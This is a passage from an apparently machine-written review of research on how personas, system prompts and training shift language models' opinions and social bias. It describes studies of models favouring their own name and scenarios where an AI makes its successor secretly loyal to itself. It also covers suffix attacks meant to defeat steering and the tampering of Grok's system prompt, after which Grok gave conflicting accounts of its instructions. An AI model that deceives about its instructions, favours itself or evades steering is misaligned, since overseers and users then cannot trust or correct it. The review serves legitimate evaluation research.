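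Researchers should also reword the persona itself. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) tried three phrasings of a persona, and the effects on 14 of 17 language measures kept the same direction under all three, though their sizes changed. In all six pairs of models that Zhou and colleagues tested, patterns of persona effects fitted under one wording predicted the effects under another less well than newly fitted patterns did. One wording may therefore be enough to establish the direction of an effect but not its size. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) points out that such variations show only that a result does not depend on one arbitrary choice. They can't identify which part of a prompt matters.

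### Could the test have detected an effect?

When a context does not have the expected effect, the prompt may be too weak or the measure too crude. Babu and colleagues tested for both problems with an answer key, a system prompt listing the author's choices on all 110 questions. In the main group of three models, the answer key raised other models' fidelity to the author from 0.863 to 0.960, so a system prompt could change the answers and the score could detect the change.

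However, copying listed answers is easier than applying a description to new questions, so the researchers also wrote 150-word descriptions of three outlooks, such as a cautious one that favours human oversight. One model answered questions while following each description, and giving another model the same description raised its fidelity to those answers by 0.198. A self-description that the first model wrote while following the outlook raised fidelity by almost as much (0.185). Models can therefore follow a general description of preferences, so the failure of their ordinary self-descriptions is more informative.

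### Option order

Many models favour an option because of its position. In the screening for the Quine Test, Llama 3.1 8B changed its usual choice on 78% of questions when the two options swapped places, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 43%. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, reversing the answer scale shifted a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale. The usual control is to ask each question in both orders and average the results. *GYROval* (2026) describes this as the only workable remedy when a model is available only through a hosted service that returns text.

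Averaging does not solve every problem. In one condition tested by Babu and colleagues, the system prompt gave 30 examples of the author's choices on other questions, always with the chosen option first. The models learned to favor the first position as well as the author's preferences. They picked the first option 62.7% of the time, compared with 49.5% under the generic prompt, and their fidelity to the author fell from 0.863 to 0.802. The drop in fidelity looked like evidence that examples of a model's choices make other models less like it.

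A simple example shows how position can cause such a loss. Suppose a model always prefers option A, but on a random quarter of occasions it picks whichever option comes first. It chooses A every time when A is first and 75% of the time when B is first, so it picks the first option 62.5% of the time, much as the real models did. Averaged over both orders, it chooses A 87.5% of the time and its fidelity to its original answers is only 0.93, so balancing makes its position bias look like indecision.

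When Babu and colleagues randomised the order of the options within the examples, the models picked the first option 51.4% of the time and the loss shrank from 0.061 to 0.043. They then used about 55 examples from questions with more stable answers, and the loss fell to 0.008, which was indistinguishable from zero. Each correction changed more than one thing, so it is unclear how much of the original loss came from position. This is a good reason to report, for every prompt, how often a model picks the first option.

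### Answer format

The answer format is usually the same in the baseline and steered runs, so it can't produce a shift by itself, but it can change the size of the shift. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a single label may exaggerate steerability by turning mixed or hedged reasoning into a definite shift. The format can also change other biases. Huang and Zhang found that GPT-5 mini favoured the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it had to restate its opinion, but the last by 23.3 points on yes/no questions.

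The control is to repeat both the baseline and the steered run in a second answer format, ideally free text. This matters most when comparing models. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), changing the format completely reversed some rankings.

Bućan and colleagues tested whether their format was suppressing refusals. When they gave DeepSeek explicit permission to refuse, it refused only 5 of 420 questions (1.2%) under three hardline personas. Suppressed refusals are therefore unlikely to explain DeepSeek's shifts. The test does not show what DeepSeek would write if asked for a paragraph, or how often the other six models would refuse.

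### Missing and refused answers

If a steering context changes which questions a model answers, the averages before and after cover different questions. In the Quine Test, 98% of replies contained a usable answer, but the unusable ones were concentrated in a few conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable answers only 55% of the time under its own 500-word description. Gemma 4 31B did so 37% of the time under a description it had written for use as a system prompt, because the description included an instruction to say it had no preferences. The fidelity score does not reflect this large change in behaviour because it covers only answered questions.

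Refusals can depend on trivial features of a persona. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that an early Gemma model refused 28.7% of the time as a "black person" and 3.0% as an "african-american person". In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B refused a survey about abortion mostly for personas that combined traits such as being young, religious and less educated. Dropping those personas would make the simulated sample less representative. Missing answers can affect the baseline too. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) reports high rates of them for several models in the control condition of one experiment. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found that base models give more invalid answers than post-trained ones, so comparisons between training stages need particular care.

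Replacing missing answers with neutral ones does not solve the problem. The first version of the software Bućan and colleagues used did this without warning. After correcting it, they recalculated the scores without the missing answers, and no average on the main axes changed by more than 0.124 points. This check covered all seven models, unlike their checks of length, temperature and refusals.

When more answers are missing, researchers can calculate the lowest and highest possible shifts. Suppose a model agrees with 60 of 100 statements at baseline. With a persona, it answers only 80 and agrees with 56 of them, or 70%, an apparent rise of 10 points. Its agreement across all 100 statements would be 56% if it had disagreed with the 20 missing ones, and 76% if it had agreed with them. The true shift could be anywhere from −4 to +16 points, so the data do not show whether agreement rose or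 fell.

### A protocol for a small study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a 200-word conservative persona shifts a model's answers to 50 policy questions, each with a conservative and a progressive option. Ten control questions about matters such as phone-case colours bring the total to 60. Every system prompt begins with the same generic instruction:

| Text after the generic instruction | Runs | What the runs test |
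|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Sampling noise |
| Neutral persona of 200 words | 2, with different texts | Presence and length of text |
| Conservative persona | 3, with different wordings | The effect, and its sensitivity to wording |
| Progressive persona | 3, with different wordings | Whether opposite content reverses the shift |
| A list of conservative answers to the 50 policy questions | 1 | Whether the study could detect a large shift |

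The model answers each question ten times per run, five times in each option order, always in a new conversation. That makes 600 calls per run and 6,600 in total. The study then proceeds as follows:

1. Before collecting data, the researcher fixes the temperature, the exact model version and the rules for unusable answers. Babu and colleagues found that a generic model name had silently given them an older version of Mistral.
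2. The calls from different runs are mixed together, so that any change to a hosted model during the study affects every condition.
3. For each question, the researcher calculates how often the model chose the conservative option in each order, averages the two figures, and subtracts the baseline.
4. The results for the persona appear beside those for the placebo, together with the rate of first-option choices and the share of usable answers.

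Invented results for the policy questions might look like this:

| Condition | Shift toward the conservative option (points) | First option chosen | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline retest | +1 | 51% | 99% |
| Neutral personas | +2, +4 | 52% | 99% |
| Conservative personas | +21, +26, +28 | 53% | 94% |
| Progressive personas | −6, −7, −11 | 52% | 97% |

The conservative persona moved the answers 25 points on average and the placebo moved them 3, so the content accounts for 22 points. Subtracting is valid here because the shifts are signed. Two fidelity scores can be compared but not subtracted in this way, because two texts may move the answers in different directions.

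If the difference between persona and placebo has a standard deviation of 30 points across questions, the mean difference has a standard error of 30 / √50, or 4.2 points, and a 95% confidence interval from about 14 to 30 points. Adding questions would narrow this interval more reliably than adding repeats, because repeats cannot reduce real differences between questions. The missing 6% of answers could change the conservative persona's result by at most 6 points, so they could not explain the shift.

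None of these runs removes the cues that all conditions share. For example, Törnberg and Schimmel argue that models infer who is asking from a bare questionnaire. The 22 points therefore apply only to that setting.

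## When does added context produce or hide social bias?

A model shows social bias when it treats or describes people differently because of their gender, ethnicity, age, disability or a similar trait. Researchers usually test for it by repeating a prompt with only the trait changed and comparing the answers. A prompt that mentions nobody's gender can't reveal a gender gap, so the baseline in this research is often a comparison between groups with no other context added.

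Added context can create a gap in how a model treats different social groups. It can also expose a bias that a test without the context missed, perhaps because the model rejects a stereotype when asked about it but applies it elsewhere. Or it can shift bias, narrowing the gap on one trait or task and widening it on another. A single test can't show whether context created a gap or exposed one, so distinguishing them requires other evidence that the bias was already there.

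### Personas in 2023

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, gave the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT 90 personas through the system prompt. They mostly asked it to say something bad about a subject such as a country, religion or race. An automated detector scored the replies from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest of five scores for each subject:

| Persona | Toxicity | Chance of answering |
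|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 86% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |

A model that plays a bad person and insults people on request is following its instructions. The type of request also affected toxicity. When ChatGPT only had to continue a given phrase, its average toxicity was 0.16 with dictator personas, compared with 0.09 with no persona. Toxicity alone doesn't show social bias, because a persona could insult everyone equally. But ChatGPT was up to three times as toxic about some groups as about others, whichever persona it had, which is evidence of bias. Without a persona, it refused most requests for insults, which would have largely hidden these differences.

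Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, found a clearer case of context exposing bias. GPT-3.5 denied that disability affects mathematical ability when asked directly, but when told to answer as a physically disabled person, it often declined to do mathematics, citing the disability. Its accuracy across 24 sets of questions was on average 33% lower in that role than in the role of an able-bodied person. Telling it to answer as "a human" made no significant difference, so role-play alone did not cause the drop.

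Refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors and are easy to spot, but other errors are not. On college mathematics questions that the model attempted in both roles, it was 39% less accurate as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter. Of the 19 personas, 80% did significantly worse than "a human" on at least one set of questions, and with GPT-4 Turbo 42% did. This threshold is lenient because each persona had 24 chances to meet it, so the size of the drops is stronger evidence.

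Later results vary by model. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that dictator personas clearly raised toxicity in Qwen and DeepSeek but hardly changed it in Hunyuan. On reasoning, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) found that describing a student persona negatively instead of positively lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.27 percentage points, a small but statistically significant drop.

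### Test scores, grades and salaries

The choice of task can decide whether a study finds any bias. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, first gave four models personas such as "You are a female" and a multiple-choice test with 100 questions in each of 18 subjects. Of 720 comparisons between personas, 5 were significant, and 2 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Chance could produce up to 36 at the 5% level, so these scores are not evidence of bias.

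They are weak evidence against it, though. If two personas get different results on ten of the 100 questions, the difference is significant only when at least nine of the ten favour the same persona, a gap of at least eight percentage points.

The results also don't show that newer models have overcome the problem that Gupta and colleagues found. The 2025 test left out the physically disabled and religious personas, which did worst in 2023, and the male, female and white personas it included had shown no significant drop in 2023 either. The older prompts also told the model to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities and to show its work, whereas the newer ones asked for a single letter, which left the model little opportunity to decline to answer on the persona's behalf.

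In the second task, the persona described the user, who gave an answer and asked whether it was correct. Where the models treated men and women significantly differently, they accepted women's answers more often, even when the answers were wrong. The wrong answers show that the models were more lenient with women, which doesn't help a student learn. Correct answers alone could not have distinguished this leniency from a higher opinion of women's knowledge.

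The third task asked what salary the user should request in a job interview in Denver. The researchers collected 30 answers for each combination of persona, field and seniority:

| Model | Significant differences between personas |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 34 of 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 Plus | 30 of 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26 of 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21 of 100 |

Models often advised women to ask for substantially less than men, and mostly advised refugees to ask for less than expatriates. Sorokovikova and colleagues then combined the personas with the highest averages into one and those with the lowest into another. In 35 of 40 comparisons, models advised the "male Asian expatriate" to ask for significantly more than the "female Hispanic refugee". An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may already have all three traits stored, so the user wouldn't need to state them together.

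The researchers conclude that salary advice reveals bias better than knowledge tests do. Salary advice is closer to a decision that affects people, but the comparison isn't quite fair. A dollar figure sampled 30 times can reveal a much smaller shift than a multiple-choice answer sampled once. The persona also described the model in the knowledge test but the user in the salary task. Asking for salary advice with the persona assigned to the model would help separate these explanations for the difference in results.

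Even the direction of a gender gap depends on the task. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models rate 60 Japanese résumés, each under 12 male and 12 female names. The same résumé scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale with a female name. A model could slightly favour a woman as a candidate and still advise her to ask for less money. The two studies used different models, so they don't show that any one model does both, but a single gender-bias score could easily average out such opposing effects.

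### Everyday choices

Few audits look beyond settings such as hiring. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for bias in ordinary decisions, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. The researchers took activities from an American time-use survey and had GPT-5.4 turn each one into a choice between two reasonable actions. The same model then made each choice while playing 20 different people from each group, defined by race, gender identity or political ideology. The atlas collects 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly.

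Some patterns recurred across unrelated scenarios. Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose formal channels, such as an official booking system, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian personas. Non-binary personas tended to choose privacy, for example by walking to a quieter restroom. In 48.6% of the scenarios, at least one group was unanimous. Unanimity is often a better sign of a stereotype than a difference between averages, because groups can really differ on average, but 20 people with different backgrounds would rarely all agree.

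The atlas can't show how common such bias is, because the researchers rewrote scenarios that showed no difference, up to three times. With four attempts at the 5% significance level, roughly 150 of the 804 combinations of activity and trait could have yielded a case by chance. But most cases are probably real. When Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max repeated 306 of them, the groups' relative order reappeared in 92.8% and 94.1%, respectively.

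Both models reused the original personas, whose personalities and preferences had been written by a language model. If that language model described non-binary people as private, the models being tested could choose the quieter restroom because of that description rather than the person's gender. Swapping only the group label in each description would test this.

Human reviewers don't resolve the matter. When 500 Americans judged which of two cases more deserved review, they agreed on repeated pairs only 52.9% of the time, barely above chance. Some dismissed a difference as realistic because it matched a stereotype they held. One thought it fitting that female personas would sound an alarm when a stranger rang, while another objected that the same choice made women look fearful.

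### Can a kinder persona make a model fairer?

Earlier work had suggested that agreeable and honest personas reduce measured bias. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Debiasing* with GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3.2. They gave each model a short description of someone high or low in one of six personality traits, then compared its bias on three tasks with its default bias.

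The first was BBQ, the stereotype test. The researchers used only questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell, and scored them as follows:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped share of errors − 1)

The bias score is the number of stereotyped errors minus the number of opposite errors, as a percentage of all questions. A score of 0 can mean either that the model made no errors or that it made equally many of each kind.

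By default, GPT-4o mini scored 0 on race and gender but 70 on physical appearance and 46.7 on social class. Personas generally left the high scores high or raised them further. The worst was low honesty, under which Llama reached 100 on both appearance and class. (The scores quoted in the paper are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 questions per category, so small changes may be noise.)

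GPT-4o mini also scored 23.3 on questions that combine race and class. Feng and colleagues interpret this as bias that a test of race alone does not detect. But their sample question compares a Hispanic truck driver with a Hispanic physics teacher, so the score may reflect class alone.

The second task asked the models to continue sentences about different groups. A persona can make everything a model writes more positive without making it fairer, so the researchers measured the average difference in sentiment between groups. Most personas had no detectable effect on these differences. The main exceptions came from GPT-4o mini, whose gaps moved in different directions:

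| Persona | Gender | Race | Politics | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 0.152 | 0.178 | 0.076 |
| High agreeableness | 0.073 | 0.037 | 0.142 | 0.096 |
| High honesty and humility | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.181 | 0.158 |
| High emotionality | 0.201 | 0.075 | 0.242 | 0.180 |

The honest persona's racial gap was about a third of the default's, but its religious gap was twice the default's. The paper calls this redistribution. Someone who tested only race would have concluded that the persona reduced bias. The agreeable persona is a weaker example of redistribution, because three of its gaps shrank and the fourth hardly grew.

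Redistribution is also the least certain result. The researchers checked their word-based sentiment scores by having another model rate a sample of the texts. The two methods agreed on the direction of overall changes in tone 75.7% of the time, but on whether a persona widened or narrowed a gap only 54.2% of the time, little better than chance. So it is fairly clear that personas change tone, but much less clear which groups gain or lose.

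### A score that can hardly rise

The third task gives the model a list of positive and negative words and two groups, such as disabled and able-bodied people, and asks it to assign every word to one of them. The score is

bias = share of negative words among those given to the marginalised group + share of positive words among those given to the other group − 1

Suppose there are ten negative words and ten positive ones. A model that assigns eight negative and two positive words to the marginalised group, and the rest to the other group, scores 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. An even split scores 0 and a fully stereotyped one scores 1.

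Without a persona, the three models already averaged 0.98, 1.00 (DeepSeek) and 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. A stable score therefore doesn't show that a persona is harmless, because a persona that strengthened the stereotype could raise the score only a little or not at all.

Most scores did not change even though they had room to fall, which counts against personas as a remedy. A few fell, one by 0.43, but isolated falls are poor evidence of improvement because random variation can only lower a score that starts at the top of the scale.

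However, the lack of a fall is less conclusive than it looks, because Feng and colleagues ran each condition once at temperature 0, which hides any change in the probabilities that leaves the most likely answer the same. The test shows that short personality descriptions rarely changed the models' first choices, but not whether the descriptions weakened the associations behind those choices.

### Created or exposed?

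Realistic detail can bring out a bias that simpler tests miss. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 whether to interview candidates whose names suggested their race and gender. With a simple prompt that included an instruction against bias, interview rates were almost equal across groups. When the prompt kept that instruction but added a company's name and culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over White and female over male candidates.

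The added details did not mention race or gender, so by the plain definition this context created the gap. But the selection rule may have exposed a preference the model already had. If a model would interview almost everyone, its interview rates for two groups can't differ much. A stricter standard forces it to choose among candidates, so the rates can differ more.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) separates the two possibilities better, although it concerns companies' products and not groups of people. The researchers asked models to pair positive and negative words with the names of two rival models. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o favoured "GPT" over "Gemini" in 98% of its pairings. Through the API, with no system prompt, it did so in 53%, close to an even split.

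One added line determined which name it preferred:

| System prompt | Pairings that favoured "GPT" over "Gemini" |
|---|---|
| None | 52.7% |
| States that the model is ChatGPT | 94.3% |
| States that the model is Gemini | 0.2% |

GPT-4o preferred "Kingo", an invented model, when the prompt gave GPT-4o that name. It had no earlier preference for Kingo that the prompt could reveal, so the context created one.

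GPT-4o seems to have already associated itself with good things at baseline, and the added line supplied the model's name. When the researchers replaced the model names with words such as "me" and "them", GPT-4o favoured "me" without any system prompt.

The even split, an average near 50%, also hid strong bias within individual conversations. Across conversations, the API scores had a standard deviation of 0.475, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a score between 0 and 1. GPT-4o must therefore have strongly favoured one name in most conversations, with only the choice of name varying.

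### Instructions to be unbiased

Lehr and colleagues repeated some of these tests in January 2026 with an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". GPT-4o's preference for its own name over Gemini's fell from 94.3% to 83.5%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's stayed at about 99%. GPT-4o also refused 65 of 480 requests, although it had refused none before.

The researchers also had both models rate job candidates and products associated with one model or another. The ratings favoured the option that matched the model's assigned identity 65.6% of the time across all the original versions, and 64.9% of the time in the six versions repeated with the instruction. Those six were chosen for their large effects, so it is fairer to compare them with the same six without the instruction. In that comparison, the average effect of identity fell from 0.32 to 0.31 points on a seven-point scale, although one effect,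 on GPT-4o's ratings of job candidates, fell by 40%.

Lehr and colleagues argue that a model merely playing a role would have switched to the role of a neutral judge, so the preference must be deeper than role-play. This argument is plausible but not decisive, because no single word in the task has a neutral answer, and the instruction doesn't specify that neutrality means giving both names an equal share of the positive words.

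Instructions about social groups have a similar record. Hoffstedde and colleagues told models to disregard the candidate's name and gender, and reported no meaningful reduction in bias. The standardised effect fell by a quarter for GPT-4o and rose for Llama. Removing the name eliminated almost all of the female advantage. Hiding information seems more reliable than asking a model to ignore it, but GPT-4o refused 42% of the résumés in which software had replaced the name with a placeholder. Karvonen and Marks also found that models could infer race from other details, such as membership of a historically Black college's alumni network.

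Their experiment shows most clearly when an instruction works. The instruction was enough in the simple hiring task, but not once the prompt contained realistic detail. The models' explanations for their decisions sounded neutral and did not reveal the bias. Editing the models' activations worked better. Moving them to a midpoint between the patterns for each pair of groups reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every case, but this requires access to the model's internals.

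Gupta and colleagues found that telling GPT-3.5 to avoid stereotypes, or to treat the persona as competent as any other human, had little or no effect on its bias, but making the persona "a physically disabled historian" for history questions significantly reduced it. The successful prompt supplied a relevant fact that contradicts the stereotype, whereas the others only told the model not to let the stereotype influence it. This approach helps only when someone knows in advance which expertise a task needs. A general instruction to assume expertise in the subject worked less well.

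## Does the baseline belong to the pretrained model, the trained assistant or the product?

Most of the baselines so far came from finished assistants that researchers queried through an API. People also describe the default behaviour of a base model, which has had no post-training, and of a consumer product such as the ChatGPT website. The three defaults can differ on the same question.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the opening "Abortion access in America should be..." before and after post-training. The base model's continuation was "a right, not a privilege", followed by a complaint that most American counties have no abortion provider. The post-trained version called the topic complex and sensitive and began listing arguments for and against. A product built on the post-trained version could give another answer, because it would add its provider's instructions and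 perhaps information about the user.

| Default | Text before the question | What can change the default |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | None, or a few words to set the scene | Pretraining data |
| Assistant queried through an API | No system prompt | Pretraining data and post-training |
| Consumer product | A hidden system prompt, sometimes with memory and a user profile | Both kinds of training, and any edit to the hidden text |

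A model's answers can differ greatly between an API and a product. For example, Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o strongly favoured its own name on the ChatGPT website but on average hardly did so through the API.

A product may not have a single baseline either. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese developer site's copy of the prompts for xAI's chatbot Grok, contains passages that the software adds only under certain settings. One tells the model that it can draw on earlier conversations with the user. In Timoneda's experiment, GPT-5.5's position on abortion shifted with the views users had expressed earlier in the conversation. Memory could plausibly carry such an effect into a new conversation, where the user would see only a bare question.

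### What pretraining leaves behind

Even a base model needs some prompt before it can answer as an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* opens each test question with "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)" and averages over eight versions of the prompt, because base models are very sensitive to wording. The paper uses "alignment prior" to mean a base model's tendencies when cast as a persona, so this baseline already includes some context.

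The researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. One model received ordinary web text. Another received the same text with documents that discuss AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, filtered out. The other two received ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The AI systems behave badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

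The test describes a scenario and offers two actions. In one scenario, an AI that is designing its successor can make it share the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions but not those in the other 1,503. All four models then went through the same post-training. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action, with no system prompt after post-training:

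| Pretraining text | Base model, covered scenarios | Base model, other scenarios | Assistant, covered scenarios | Assistant, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| AI documents removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, and much of it remained. On the scenarios they covered, the gap between the model trained on those documents and the ordinary model shrank from 36 points to 22. The gap was similar on the other scenarios, so the model had not simply memorised the right answers.

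Post-training changed the ranking of the models, however. The model that read about badly behaved AI made the most misaligned choices before post-training and the second fewest afterwards. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. When they added such documents only in a short final stage of pretraining, the rate of misaligned choices was 73.5% before post-training and 46% after it, the highest of any model they trained. A base model's default is therefore a poor guide to the assistant's default unless we also know when the model learned it.

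Short system prompts had a smaller effect than the pretraining data. The line "You are a helpful AI assistant" raised the ordinary assistant's rate of misaligned choices from 35% to 40%. Describing the assistant as "helpful, honest, and harmless" instead brought it to 34%. Many studies treat a line like the first one as a neutral baseline.

These results come from one training run per condition and from models far smaller than commercial ones. The post-training safety data mostly covered misuse and toxic content, while the test covered deception and power seeking, so more relevant post-training might have erased more of the difference. The effect may also be narrow, since the base models hardly differed on a test of the Big Five personality traits. The study did not test political opinions.

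### How much of the assistant is already in the base model?

Post-training may mostly select behaviour that a base model can already produce. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested this by using prompts alone to try to make the base version of Llama 2 7B answer like its chat version. Their simplest prompt contained instructions for an assistant and three example exchanges written by people. On 434 controversial questions, this prompt raised the base model's helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4, from 2.2 to 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for the chat model.

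To compare content, the researchers reduced each answer to a set of word stems and calculated

similarity = number of stems in both answers / number of stems in either answer

Two of the chat model's answers to the same question had an average similarity of 0.34 on open-ended questions, such as requests for advice, and 0.36 on the controversial ones. With the most effective prompts, the base model's answers reached 0.33 and 0.31, respectively. Lake and colleagues conclude that the chat model's behaviour can be recovered from the base model without fine-tuning.

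However, the most effective prompts included a summary of the chat model's answer to the same question. The researchers also drew five answers from the base model and looked for the one closest to the chat model's, because they wanted to know only whether some of the answers would be similar. This is good evidence that the base model can write such answers, but it would rarely do so by default. The three-example prompt is a fairer test of how much general context can do, and it closed about 70% of the gap in helpfulness.

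The study also found that on the controversial questions, which could all be answered with yes or no, the base model mostly picked one answer while the chat model mostly presented both sides. An average score would hide this difference. Suppose a base model says yes five times out of ten and no the other five, while an assistant presents both sides every time. If "both" counts as the midpoint, the two have the same average, even though each of the base model's answers gives only one side.

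### The same push before and after post-training

The base model in Tam's study had no consistent political position. It defended abortion rights but completed the prompt "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". When the prompt mentioned the Heritage Foundation, it wrote in the foundation's voice. The post-trained version gave balanced descriptions in each case. This could mean that post-training removed the model's partisan associations, or that it only stopped the model from expressing them.

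Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into separate patterns called features. Some features correspond to recognisable content, such as progressive advocacy or attacks on Joe Biden. Tam added the same amount of a feature to the activations of both the base model and the post-trained model while they completed 12 prompts. With the anti-Biden feature, the base model wrote that federal diversity programmes "are a joke", while the post-trained model still described them neutrally. With the progressive feature, the base model called the programmes a moral imperative, while the post-trained model again stayed balanced.

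Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure intact but disconnects it from the output. The outputs contrast strikingly, but Tam shows this through quoted examples and does not score the 360 outputs from each model for partisanship. The twelve prompts, some of them not political, are also a small sample of political writing.

Part of the argument that the structure remains is also weaker than it looks. A linear probe gives each set of activations *h* a partisan score, and the feature *d* shifted this score equally in both models. But this follows from the arithmetic:

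new score = (h + αd) · ω = h · ω + αd · ω

Here *α* is the strength of the push and *ω* is the probe's direction. The shift, *αd · ω*, does not depend on *h*, so it would be the same in a model with no information about politics. The probe was also fitted only to the post-trained model, so, as Tam acknowledges, the base model's scores cannot be read as partisan. This limits what one can conclude from the fourfold drop in the range of scores after post-training.

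The evidence is better that the post-trained model still represents partisanship. The probe separates tweets by Republicans and Democrats well in that model, and Tam reports that pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction reversed its stance in earlier experiments. If so, post-training has not fully severed the connection between the representation and the model's stance. At the same strength, a push along the probe's direction moves the partisan score about eight times as far as the anti-Biden feature does. A weakened connection would therefore fit both results, and testing single features at much higher strengths could help check that explanation.

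Post-training may also have taught the model to avoid taking sides in general, not only on politics. Asked to complete "The best way to cook a steak is", the post-trained model began with "a matter of personal preference" and then listed several methods, while the base model recommended searing it. The study covers only one small model, so it does not show whether other developers' methods have the same effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, at least, a balanced default does not show that the model lacks partisan associations.

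### A separate channel for steering

An ordinary language model receives the developer's instructions and everyone else's text through the same input, so later text can weaken a system prompt. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a separate input for steering from the start of pretraining. They explain the usual problem much as the mixture account does, saying that the model has to infer from the text which source it is continuing, such as Wikipedia or Reddit, so a few sentences in the style of Reddit can pull it toward writing like Reddit. If the source is given as a separate input, the model no longer has to infer it.

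The researchers built the channel in four steps:

1. They divided the training documents into segments and used a sparse autoencoder to label each segment with the features it contained.
2. They grouped the features into 844 units, each with a description in plain language.
3. They trained the model to predict each segment from the preceding text and the segment's labels. They also spliced documents together, which made the preceding text less informative and the labels more useful.
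4. They let the text-generating part of the model read the labels but not alter them.

To steer the finished model, MANCELLE-3B, a user sets the units directly or describes the desired content in a sentence, which software converts into units. Castillo and colleagues then attacked the steering with text. Another language model wrote up to eight suffixes for the user's request, trying to remove the chosen content from the reply while keeping it fluent. A judge model scored how much of the content remained:

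| Model | Steering method | Share of the effect that survived |
|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B | Separate channel | 92% |
| Pythia 2.8B, trained on steered conversations | Prompt | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Prompt | 26% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Prompt | 19% |

The Pythia result suggests that training on steered conversations can provide much of this robustness without a separate channel. The models differed more clearly under stronger attacks, with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning defeating the steering for 21 of 47 concepts in the Pythia model but only 2 of 37 in MANCELLE-3B. Without an attack, however, the Pythia model was easier to steer.

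MANCELLE-3B is also much less capable than Qwen2.5 3B, scoring 35% on a standard knowledge test compared with Qwen's 57%, though Qwen was trained on over 20 times as much text. Attacks that wrote directly into MANCELLE-3B's internal numerical values removed most of the steering. The tests used a general set of concepts, so they do not show whether such a channel would hold a political position steady.

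When nobody sets the units, MANCELLE-3B predicts them from the text it has processed so far, so a separate channel would not give the model a context-free default. A study of its baseline would have to report the state of the channel as well as the prompt. If a commercial product used this design, its provider could steer it without changing the system prompt.

### When a product's default changed overnight

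On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling users of the social network X about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. CNBC Africa reported that CNBC had reproduced the behaviour from several accounts.

xAI blamed the system prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes its statement that someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 that morning. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company also admitted that whoever made the change had circumvented its code review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported.

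Outsiders could not fully check this account, because xAI never released the altered prompt. But the sudden start and quick end of the behaviour fit an edited prompt better than retraining. If the account is right, the model's weights stayed the same and only the product's baseline changed. xAI's statement was only about the bot on X, so a researcher who tested Grok through the API that day might have found nothing unusual.

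Asking the chatbot about its instructions was not a reliable way to check them. According to CNBC Africa, Grok first told users that it "was instructed to address the topic", but by the next morning it said it was not programmed to discuss it. Changing a prompt can change a model's answers about the prompt as well as about politics.

xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change, as IT-Online reported. Publication helps only if the published text matches the text in use. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, xAI blamed another faulty prompt and quoted a line from it. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this line did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts.

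### Detecting hidden steering from answers alone

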